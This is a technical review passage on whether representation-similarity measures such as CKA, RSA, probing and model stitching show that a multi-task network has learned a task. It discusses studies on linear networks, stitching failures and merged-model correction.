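A perfect match at one layer does not constrain what later layers compute. If the hidden layers of two networks copy their inputs, the CKA between those layers is 1, but one network's output layer could judge sentiment while the other's counts words. Similarly, $E$ and the translation specialist could match exactly at layer 12 and diverge from layer 13 onwards.

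*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves how far representation similarity and function can vary independently in a simple kind of network. The network has two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, so for an input $x$ its hidden activations are $W_1 x$ and its output is $W_2 W_1 x$. The analysis covers every pair of weight matrices that achieves the lowest possible squared error on the training data. The results don't depend on how the weights were found, but they require the hidden layer to be at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output.

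A simplified case shows where the freedom comes from. Let each input feature $i$ have its own hidden unit, with incoming weight $a_i$ and outgoing weight $b_i$. The output depends only on the product

$$s_i = a_i b_i ,$$

but the feature's variance in the hidden layer is proportional to $a_i^2$. For two features, incoming weights of 10 and 1 with outgoing weights of 0.1 and 1 compute the same function as incoming weights of 1 and 10 with outgoing weights of 1 and 0.1. If the inputs have equal variance, the hidden variances are 100 and 1 in one network and 1 and 100 in the other, the same swap that gave a CKA of 0.02 in the earlier two-feature example.

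The hidden layer can also carry inputs that are irrelevant to the task, as long as the output weights cancel them. Together, these freedoms allow almost any arrangement of the inputs in the hidden layer. Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the inputs in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's answers.

Keeping the weights small removes most of this freedom. In the simplified case, the sum $a_i^2 + b_i^2$ is smallest when both weights equal $\sqrt{s_i}$, so the task determines the variance of each feature. The researchers distinguish four sets of solutions:

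| Solutions included | Do the training data fix the pairwise similarities? | Lowest expected error under |
|---|---|---|
| All that reach the minimum error | No | – |
| Those with the smallest combined map $W_2W_1$ | No | Noise in the inputs |
| Those with the smallest hidden activations and output weights | Yes | Noise in the weights |
| Those with the smallest weights in both layers | Yes | Noise in the inputs, and also in the weights if the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance |

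Noise in the inputs passes through the whole network, so its effect depends only on the product $W_2W_1$ and not on the hidden layer. Noise in $W_2$ has more effect when the hidden activations are large, and noise in $W_1$ has more effect when the output weights are large. Up to constants, the extra error from noise in the weights is

$$\|W_1X\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2 ,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the training inputs. Minimising this quantity leads to a single geometry, apart from rotations and reflections. Good performance on new data does not have the same effect, since networks with very different hidden geometries can generalise equally well.

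Comparing two low-norm networks is therefore safer, but both must also have minimised the same quantity. Minimising the quantities in the last two rows of the table usually leads to different geometries, so networks that compute the same function can still have a similarity score below 1.

In simulations, Braun and colleagues moved networks randomly among equally good solutions. When the training data did not fix the geometry of the representations, RSA scores between two networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. Linear regression was also misleading, because a hidden layer that kept irrelevant inputs contained more information and could very accurately predict the activations of a network that computed a different function.

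### From linear networks to trained ones

The proofs cover only linear networks, but Braun and colleagues showed a similar freedom to change representations in a nonlinear network that recognised handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted digit for any training image. A simpler change is to add hidden units with no outgoing connections. These units don't affect the output, but a researcher can use them to change the CKA score as much as they like.

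These are deliberate constructions, and ordinary training may rarely produce anything so extreme. Braun and colleagues note that gradient descent tends toward certain solutions, and their digit network developed a task-specific geometry when it started from small weights. But fine-tuning a model like Llama 2 starts from large pre-trained weights, which gives us less reason to expect a low-norm solution. Even so, arbitrary differences between $E$ and $C_t$ are less likely when both start from the same checkpoint.

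Ordinary training can also produce real differences in how networks solve a task. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) studied thousands of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. They report that networks with equal performance on the same memory or decision task can solve it in very different ways internally.

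*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to find different solutions to the same task by training each new network with a penalty for activity that a linear regression could predict from earlier networks. The resulting networks solved the same tasks with different geometry and dynamics. A low similarity score between two competent networks may therefore correctly indicate that they work differently, but it is weak evidence about whether both know the task.

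### What exact similarity guarantees

The theorem by Almudévar and Ortega mentioned earlier seems to offer a way back from similarity to task knowledge. For them, representational similarity means that once we know either of two representations, $Z_1$ or $Z_2$, the other adds no information about the input $X$:

$$I(X; Z_1 \mid Z_2) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad I(X; Z_2 \mid Z_1) = 0 ,$$

where $I$ is conditional mutual information. Functional similarity has the same definition with the task's answer $Y$ in place of $X$. Since a deterministic answer contains nothing that was not already in the input, representational similarity guarantees functional similarity for every such task.

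Two layers can preserve the same task information and still have dissimilar representations, because they may also preserve different details that are irrelevant to the task. If two layers agree on a detailed task, however, they must also agree on any coarser task derived from it. Almudévar and Ortega tested this second claim on photographs with 100 detailed classes grouped into 20 broader ones. They found that pairs of layers were at least as similar in function on the broader classes as on the detailed ones, apart from rare exceptions, which they attribute to optimisation noise.

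A high CKA score does not guarantee that two networks share the same task knowledge. The definition requires the two representations to contain exactly the same information. A version for restricted predictors, such as linear maps, still requires each representation to be recoverable from the other without loss.

To get a graded score, Almudévar and Ortega measured how much of one layer's variance they could reconstruct from the other layer using a rotation and uniform scaling. CKA is related to this score only empirically. In simple fully connected networks, CKA tracked the score closely ($R^2$ = 0.937) and SVCCA less closely (0.650).

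Even the reconstruction score can be high when a feature is missing, because it measures the share of variance explained. In Lampinen's basic network, the hard feature explained about 5 per cent of the variance, so a reconstruction that omitted it entirely could still score about 0.95. The average relation between CKA and this score can't show whether that happened in a particular pair.

The guarantee also covers only information that an ideal predictor could extract. Any two layers that preserve the whole input satisfy the definition, even in untrained networks. So representational similarity in this sense can't show that $E$ learned anything from the task, or that its later layers use the information.

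### Whether variance should count

Some of the apparent distortion may be meaningful, because variance affects later learning. Lampinen and colleagues took networks that had already learned an easy and a hard feature, then trained new classifiers on their representations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on the two features about equally when both were weak predictors, but relied much more on the easy one when both were strong. This fits Kornblith's argument that gradient descent learns first from directions with high variance.

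A low CKA score with the hard-task control may therefore correctly predict that a new classifier built on $E$ would make little use of the hard feature. But it doesn't show that $E$ can't use the feature, since the original output layer read both features perfectly despite the tenfold difference in variance. Variance is relevant to how prominent a feature is and how easily further training could use it, but it is a poor measure of whether the network has learned the task.

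Lampinen and colleagues (2025) accept that one might not want to call the difference in variance a "bias", since it results from real differences between the features. They object to the conclusions researchers draw from it. They also note that $E$ looks similar to the easy-only network because the two share a computation, so the high score is informative but incomplete.

### Whitening the activations

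Whitening rescales a layer's activations so that every direction has the same variance. Comparing whitened activations with CKA gives a CCA-type score, in which the easy feature no longer outweighs the hard one. For the two XOR networks, whitening raises the score from 0.20 to 0.50. The score can't go higher because only one of the two directions in each network has a match in the other.

Whitening also gives irrelevant directions the same weight as useful ones. The last hidden layer of Lampinen and colleagues' network has 64 units but feeds only two outputs, so, as they point out, all but two of its dimensions are irrelevant to behaviour. If all 64 directions were active, a perfect match on the hard feature would contribute 1/64 (1.6 per cent) to the whitened score. In a Llama 2 layer with 4,096 active directions, one matching direction would contribute 0.02 per cent.

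Removing low-variance directions before comparing representations, as SVCCA does, reduces noise but may remove the feature the researcher is looking for. In one of the 2024 networks, keeping two principal components was enough to preserve the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four. Adding more easy features pushed the hard one into components with even lower variance. In a model trained on 60 tasks, many features could occupy higher-variance components than the one the researcher is looking for.

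Whitening can therefore reveal that a low CKA score comes from a difference in emphasis, but an average over thousands of whitened directions is still unlikely to detect one missing or newly learned feature. Switching to another standard measure may not help much either, since the 2024 study found similar distortions in RSA with cosine distance.

### Comparing only the task-relevant directions

Comparing only the directions in each layer that predict the task's labels addresses the problem more directly than whitening, because it removes both the dominant easy feature and the irrelevant directions. Harvey and colleagues define one version of this comparison, which measures agreement for a single chosen target.

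If a researcher compares only the part of the activations that a two-valued label predicts, such as whether a review is favourable, every favourable review gets one vector and every unfavourable review gets another. After centering, any two layers that carry even a slight trace of the label have a CKA of exactly 1. The researcher should instead project the real activations onto the chosen directions and compare them on new inputs.

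Even then, two accurate layers will agree largely because both separate the labels, so the score mainly shows that the task's answer can be decoded from both. It no longer shows whether $E$ reaches the answer the same way the specialist does, and it loses the advantage of not needing labels.

To compare the methods as well, the researcher has to keep the intermediate features, such as AND and OR in the XOR example. Lampinen and colleagues could do this because they knew which four inputs determined the hard feature and could list all 16 combinations. No such list exists for translation. A researcher could test narrower features, such as the tense of the French verb, but might miss some she didn't think of.

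### Combining several measures

In *Integrated representational signatures strengthen specificity in brains and models*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) combine similarity measures using Similarity Network Fusion, a method from biology. For each measure, they build a network in which each item, such as a model, is linked most strongly to its nearest neighbours. They then update each network 20 times using the average of the others, and average the results. This strengthens links that appear under several measures and weakens inconsistent ones.

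They tested the method on recordings from human visual areas and on 35 image models from six families. Its score for separating brain regions was nearly five times that of the best single measure, and it also separated the model families better. A plain average of the measures did not achieve this. Applying the same repeated updating to one measure alone would be a useful test, because updating from neighbours may itself sharpen clusters.

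A method that separates families of models may still fail to detect task knowledge. Fusing similarity measures can reduce errors that affect only one measure, but it may strengthen errors that several share. If CKA, RSA and Procrustes all place $E$ beside the easy-only control because the easy feature dominates $E$'s variance, fusion will strengthen that link. Fusion also requires a collection of networks to define neighbours, so it can't improve a single comparison between $E$ and one specialist.

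A researcher with dozens of single-task models could combine the scores at each layer, but should first run the test proposed earlier for single measures, using multi-task models trained with and without a particular task.

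## Checking similarity results against what the network does

Suppose $E$ and the translation specialist have a CKA of 0.95 at layer 12, and a researcher concludes that $E$ holds translation knowledge there. If she is right, the specialist's upper layers should be able to translate using $E$'s activations from layer 12, and $E$ should translate worse once she removes what the two models share. Testing these predictions measures task knowledge more directly than a similarity score does, though these tests can also give false positives.

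### Probes with control tasks

Probing can compare several models on one task, although Zhao and colleagues set it aside because probes for different tasks have scores in different units. To check the review task, the researcher trains the same kind of probe, a linear classifier, on the layer-12 activations of each of four models: $E$, the review specialist, the starting checkpoint and an other-task control. If the probes classify 90 per cent of new reviews correctly for $E$ and the specialist but only 75 per cent for the other two (invented figures), training on reviews probably made the verdict easier to read from that layer.

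A control task with random labels shows how much of this accuracy the probe could have achieved by memorising. The researcher randomly labels each film A or B and trains the probe to predict a film's label from its reviews. The probe can succeed on new reviews only by memorising which films have which label. The researcher has to label films rather than individual reviews because a random label for one review would not help the probe predict the label of another, and every probe would score about 50 per cent on new reviews.

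If the probe scores 90 per cent on verdicts and 85 per cent on the random labels, it is flexible enough to learn almost anything, so its score on verdicts is weak evidence about the layer. This is a risk with 4,096 units, because a linear classifier can usually divide 500 training inputs into any two groups without error.

Even a probe that passes this test shows only that the information is available. $E$'s later layers may never use it.

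### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, tests whether one network can work with another's activations. The researcher joins the first $i$ layers of $E$, written $f_{\le i}$, to the specialist's layers after layer $j$, written $g_{>j}$, through a trained map $T$:

$$h(x) = g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big)$$

She freezes both networks and trains only $T$, usually an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). If the joined network performs the task about as well as the specialist, she concludes that $E$'s layer $i$ provides enough information for the specialist's upper layers to perform the task.

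*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA, bounds the error of a stitched model. Such a bound must still allow large errors on tasks that depend on a low-variance feature, because CKA can miss such features.

The map can also learn part of the task. An affine map between two layers of Llama 2 7B has about 256 times as many parameters as a rank-8 LoRA update to a matrix of the same size. The same paper suggests measuring this unwanted learning by stitching from a randomly initialised network. If random lower layers do almost as well as $E$'s lower layers, the map or the upper layers account for most of the performance.

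### When stitching succeeds for the wrong reason

In 2022, *Model Stitching* reported that stitching small ResNets could give high accuracy in unexpected cases, such as when a late layer fed into a much earlier one. In *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity looked for the cause in ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision Transformers trained on CIFAR-10.

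They first tested whether each measure rated every layer as most similar to itself, as any similarity measure should. CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance passed every time. Stitching with a map trained on the labels passed only 64 per cent of the time for the ResNets and 24 per cent for the Transformers. In one ResNet, they could feed the output of the last of eight blocks back in after the first block with almost no loss of accuracy.

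Balogh and Jelasity then trained detectors to tell a layer's normal activations from unusual ones. In most cases the detectors could separate the map's output from normal activations almost perfectly, so the map had produced unusual activations that the upper layers still turned into correct labels.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that two networks can be joined successfully without having any relevant information in common. They trained one network to recognise plain coloured squares and another to recognise greyscale handwritten digits. They then connected the colour network's lower layers to the digit network's upper layers through a map, which they trained to assign each colour to a digit. The joined network classified every square correctly, wherever they made the join, while the digit network alone classified about 99 per cent of digits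 correctly.

Smith and colleagues also replaced the first network with noise. They generated a random vector for each class, added further noise to create thousands of examples, and fed these through a trained map into a network that recognises ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was below 5 per cent at the first two joining points, 97 per cent at the third and 100 per cent after that. In another test, they joined a photograph network to one that identifies birds by their songs. With the join just before the classifier, the combined network recognised ten kinds of photograph with 88 per cent accuracy, compared with the birdsong network's 78 per cent on its own task.

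Smith and colleagues think stitching works in these cases mainly because the activations form well-separated clusters. The map only has to send each cluster to a place that the upper layers assign to the right class. When they made the noise clusters overlap more, accuracy fell. They also joined a digit network to itself and trained the map on labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 produced the answer 8. This worked especially well in the later layers.

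These results make stitching a weak test for the review task. Joining $E$ to the review specialist will probably succeed whenever $E$ separates favourable from unfavourable reviews, and a linear probe can establish that with less work. The researcher can train a second map with the verdicts reversed. If the second map works just as well, the first map's success doesn't show that $E$ and the specialist represent verdicts in the same way.

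Translation should be harder to fake, because the upper layers need the content of the sentence, not just one of a few labels. But even detailed output can be faked. Smith and colleagues joined an encoder trained on pictures of clothing to a decoder trained on handwritten digits, and the combined network turned pictures of clothing into digit-like images.

A failed stitch is also hard to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity consider label-trained stitching suitable for showing that two networks are not functionally similar, because the map is trained directly to perform the task. Smith and colleagues reply that training may not have found a good map. A failure would be more convincing if it persisted across several learning rates and starting points.

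### Stitching without labels

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, which trains the map to reproduce the second network's activations without using any labels:

$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}_x \,\big\| T(f_{\le i}(x)) - g_{\le j}(x) \big\|$$

One check is to fit a linear regression from one layer to the other, run the upper layers on the predicted activations, and measure accuracy. The regression error can be small even when the regression misses a weak feature, but if the task depends on that feature, the joined network's accuracy will drop.

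Direct matching always rated a layer as most similar to itself. It also identified corresponding layers in separately trained ResNets 66 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for label-trained stitching and 96 per cent for CKA. All three did much worse on the Transformers, where CKA was best at 35 per cent. For Llama 2, a researcher would need to fit the map on far more tokens than a layer has units.

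Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that removing the labels does not fully solve the problem. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 images with added coloured pixels that revealed the class. It relied on the pixels so heavily that it did only slightly better than chance on ordinary images. When they stitched it to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and tested the pair on images with the added pixels, agreement with the ordinary network was high in the deep layers, even with direct matching.

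Their solution uses pairs of inputs that the first network represents almost identically. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the first network's activations at the joining layer nearly match those for the image. They train the map to reproduce the second network's response to the adjusted noise, then test it on real images. If the second network responds differently to the adjusted noise and the image, the map learns the wrong response for the image and agreement falls.

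With this method, agreement for the pixel-trained network quickly dropped to chance. Across the networks Athanasiadis and colleagues compared, agreement fell more sharply the more the first network's training differed from the second's. But they tested only image classifiers, and a version of the method failed to match one large vision Transformer with itself. The method would also need changes for language models, since words can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can.

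### Swapping and freezing layers

When $E$ and the specialist start from the same checkpoint, the researcher can try joining them without a map by running $E$'s first 12 layers followed by the specialist's layers 13 to 32. This join has no new parameters to train, so it can't learn the task. She should also try the starting checkpoint's first 12 layers in place of $E$'s. If the specialist's upper layers translate equally well from those, $E$'s training wasn't necessary.

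A poor result may only mean that the layers no longer fit together, for example because $E$'s training rotated the activations at layer 12. Direct matching could correct the rotation.

She can also swap layers within $E$. If $E$ used LoRA, switching off the corrections in layers 10 to 15 restores those layers to their checkpoint weights. She can then compare the drop in translation performance with the drop on every other task. A drop in translation alone would be more informative than a drop on every task, because Liu and colleagues found that largely the same layers of Llama 2 7B Chat mattered for all their datasets.

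Freezing layers before fine-tuning, as Zhao proposes, tests only whether those layers need to change. $E$ may still store translation knowledge in layers that didn't need to change.

### Removing directions

A narrower intervention removes particular directions from a layer's activations while the network runs. If the columns of $U$ are orthonormal directions, the edited activations are

$$X' = X - XUU^\top .$$

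The researcher might choose the directions in $E$ that best predict the translation specialist's activations but not those of the other specialists. If removing them harms translation much more than it harms other tasks, and more than removing random directions with the same total variance harms translation, $E$ uses something it shares with the translation specialist.

A small drop is weaker evidence because, if she edits only the last token, later layers may recover the missing information from the other tokens through attention. A large drop could also occur because the edited activations are unlike any that the later layers received in training.

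In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested the similarity measures themselves by removing principal components from the last layer of BERT-base, one at a time, starting with those that explained the least variance. At each stage, they compared the reduced layer with the original and trained a linear probe on it to classify the sentiment of film reviews. As a baseline, they used the dissimilarity between two BERT models pre-trained from different random weights.

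The probe's accuracy was 80 per cent before they removed anything, and guessing would give 50. The table shows how many components they had to remove before each measure gave a greater dissimilarity than the baseline:

| Measure | Components removed | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

When CKA fell below the baseline, only about 23 of the 768 components remained and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. $E$ could therefore lose that much sentiment information and still be as similar to the specialist, by CKA, as two models that differ only in their random seed are to each other. The baseline would probably be stricter for specialists fine-tuned from one checkpoint, so CKA should detect a loss earlier in that case.

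### Do the scores follow behaviour?

Ding and colleagues also tested the measures on large collections of networks. From each collection, they chose the representation $A$ with the highest accuracy on some test. For every other representation $B$, they calculated the gap in accuracy, $|f(A)-f(B)|$, and the dissimilarity, $d(A,B)$. A useful measure should give larger dissimilarities where the gap is larger, so they computed the rank correlation between the two. These are the Spearman correlations:

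| What varied | Test of behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT layer and pre-training seed | Probe on questions and answers | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| BERT layer and pre-training seed | Sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Removed components and pre-training seed | Sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
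| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| ResNet layer and seed | Probe on 100 image classes | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| ResNet seed | Corrupted photographs | 0.060 | 0.041 | – |

(They could not compute PWCCA for the ResNets, which had more units than there were images.)

The high correlations in the first two rows depend heavily on differences in depth. Distant layers differ a lot in both their activations and their probe accuracy, so even a crude measure can rank them. Comparisons of $E$ with a specialist usually pair layers at the same depth, which removes this source of variation.

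The test with fine-tuning seeds is closer to that situation. Its 100 models were all fine-tuned from one BERT checkpoint to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent on pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words. Similarity scores computed on ordinary sentences partly predicted these differences. CKA had the weakest correlation, 0.462, which accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank.

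When both seeds varied, the correlations were much lower. None of these tests included a multi-task model either.

Ding and colleagues recommended Procrustes distance because it did consistently well in most of their tests. Balogh and Jelasity later repeated two of the tests on ResNets and vision Transformers with three image datasets, and disagreed. This table gives the range of Spearman correlations over the six combinations:

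| Measure | Removing components | Varying layer and seed |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.63 to 0.90 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| PWCCA | 0.78 to 0.95 | 0.42 to 0.91 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.72 to 0.86 | Not significant to 0.99 |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.89 to 0.98 |

The repeat confirmed the main weaknesses of CKA and PWCCA, but Procrustes distance was unreliable when the layer and seed varied. Direct matching looks best overall. It also has an advantage because its score is an accuracy on the task, while the other measures use no labels.

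### Choosing where a network branches

If similarity scores capture something about tasks, they should help with decisions that depend on how tasks are related. One such decision is how many layers a multi-task network should share before it splits into separate branches. Vandenhende, Georgoulis and colleagues (2019), in *Branched Multi-Task Networks*, use RSA to make it:

1. Train a separate network for each task, all with the same encoder design.
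2. Run the same 500 images through every network. At several depths, build each network's RSA table, with one minus the Pearson correlation as the dissimilarity.
3. At each depth, compute the Spearman correlation between every two networks' tables. This is the affinity of the two tasks, and one minus the affinity is their dissimilarity.
4. List every possible branching tree that fits a limit on the number of parameters.
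5. At each depth, take the largest dissimilarity within each group of tasks that share a branch, and average these over the groups. Add up the averages over all depths and choose the tree with the lowest total.

In an invented example, the dissimilarity at one depth is 0.2 between outlining objects and separating individual objects, 0.4 between outlining objects and estimating distance, and 0.5 between separating objects and estimating distance. Keeping the three tasks together gives a dissimilarity score of 0.5. Giving distance estimation its own branch lowers the score to (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1. Splitting up all three tasks lowers it to 0, so the method would always do this if the limit on parameters allowed it.

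They tested the method on three tasks for street scenes (Cityscapes) and five for indoor scenes (Taskonomy). The table gives each design's size in millions of parameters and its average change in performance compared with separate single-task networks:

| Design | Cityscapes | Taskonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 138M, 0% | 224M, 0% |
| One shared encoder | 92M, −3.33% | 130M, −22.50% |
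| Branched, small | 107M, −2.68% | 174M, −11.88% |
| Branched, medium | 114M, −1.84% | 188M, −12.66% |
| Branched, large | 116M, −0.96% | 196M, −4.93% |

Branching recovered much of the loss from sharing, but the branched networks were also larger, so comparisons at equal size are better evidence for RSA. On Taskonomy, an earlier method that groups tasks by whether the same examples are difficult for them lost 24.5, 48.32 and 8.48 per cent at the three sizes. On 40 facial attributes, the RSA grouping reached 91.46 per cent accuracy, compared with 90.79 for the earlier method at nearly the same size.

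Because Cityscapes has few tasks, Vandenhende and colleagues could train every grouping that results from branching in the last three blocks of the encoder. In most cases, their method had chosen the best grouping for the given size. This is good evidence that RSA scores contain useful information about which tasks can share layers.

However, Vandenhende and colleagues computed similarity scores only between single-task networks, never between the finished multi-task network and a specialist, so their results don't show that a high score between $E$ and $C_t$ means $E$ has learned task $t$.

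### Predicting transfer between tasks

Vandenhende and colleagues took the idea of comparing tasks by RSA from Dwivedi and Roig, who used it in 2019 to choose tasks for transfer learning. In transfer learning, a network trained on one task is the starting point for learning another. For example, to choose a good starting point for estimating distance, one compares a network trained to estimate distance with networks trained on other tasks and picks a task with a similar representation.

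The main benefit of RSA is that it takes less compute than the earlier approach, which measured transfer directly and would require testing 650 ordered pairs for 26 tasks. RSA needs only one trained network per task, and comparing the networks afterwards takes little compute. In Park's small map-reading models, CKA between single-task models also correlated with how much fine-tuning on one task helped another.

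Dwivedi and Roig's scores also compare single-task networks with each other. High similarity between two of these networks may predict that one task will help with the other, but it doesn't show what any particular multi-task model has learned.

### Correcting a merged model

Research on model merging does compare a multi-task model with its specialists. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery for Multi-Task Model Merging*, merged eight image classifiers that had been fine-tuned from the same vision Transformer. For each task, they measured the average absolute difference between the merged model's activations $Z_E$ and the specialist's activations $Z_C$, just before the classifier:

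$$d_t = \frac{1}{kN}\,\|Z_E - Z_C\|_1 ,$$

where $N$ is the number of test images and $k$ the number of units. Unlike CKA, this distance changes if one set of activations rotates. That makes sense here, because a classifier that works on the specialist's activations would fail on a rotated copy of them.

The merging methods with smaller distances were more accurate. Averaging the weights gave the largest distance and an average accuracy of 65.8 per cent. Task Arithmetic, which adds the specialists' weight changes to the starting checkpoint, reached 69.1 per cent. AdaMerging, which learns how much of each change to add, had the smallest distance and reached 80.1 per cent.

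Yang and colleagues then trained a small correction module $\Phi_t$ for each task. It takes the merged model's activations $Z_E$ and estimates how they differ from the specialist's activations $Z_C$. Subtracting this estimate gives the corrected activations, $Z_E - \Phi_t(Z_E)$. Training minimises the distance between the corrected activations and $Z_C$ on the test images, without using their labels. Yang and colleagues report that correction significantly improved accuracy on all three sizes of Transformer they tried.

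*SurgeryV2* (2024) found differences between merged models and specialists at every layer and extended the correction to the deeper parts of the network. It also reports that Task Arithmetic with the original correction averaged 66.9 and 68.6 per cent on merged BERT models, in two tests of four text tasks each. These averages can't be compared with the 69.1 per cent for images before correction, so they don't show how much accuracy the correction added.

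Yang and colleagues argue that the distance directly causes poor performance. The ranking of the merging methods only weakly supports this, since the methods differ in many ways besides the distance. The correction is much better evidence, because it is trained only to reduce the distance, and accuracy rises as a result.

But a gain is almost inevitable when the correction comes just before the classifier. If the distance reached zero, the classifier would receive exactly the specialist's activations and give the same answers, even if the merged model had known nothing about the task and the module had supplied everything. Each module also adds parameters for its own task and learns from the specialist's responses to the test images, so the gain might reflect this extra training more than knowledge already in the merged model.

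One could separate these explanations by training the same module on the starting checkpoint. If the corrected checkpoint became as accurate as the corrected merged model, the merged model's task knowledge would have contributed little. If the corrected merged model did much better, the module was probably making usable the knowledge that the merged model already had.
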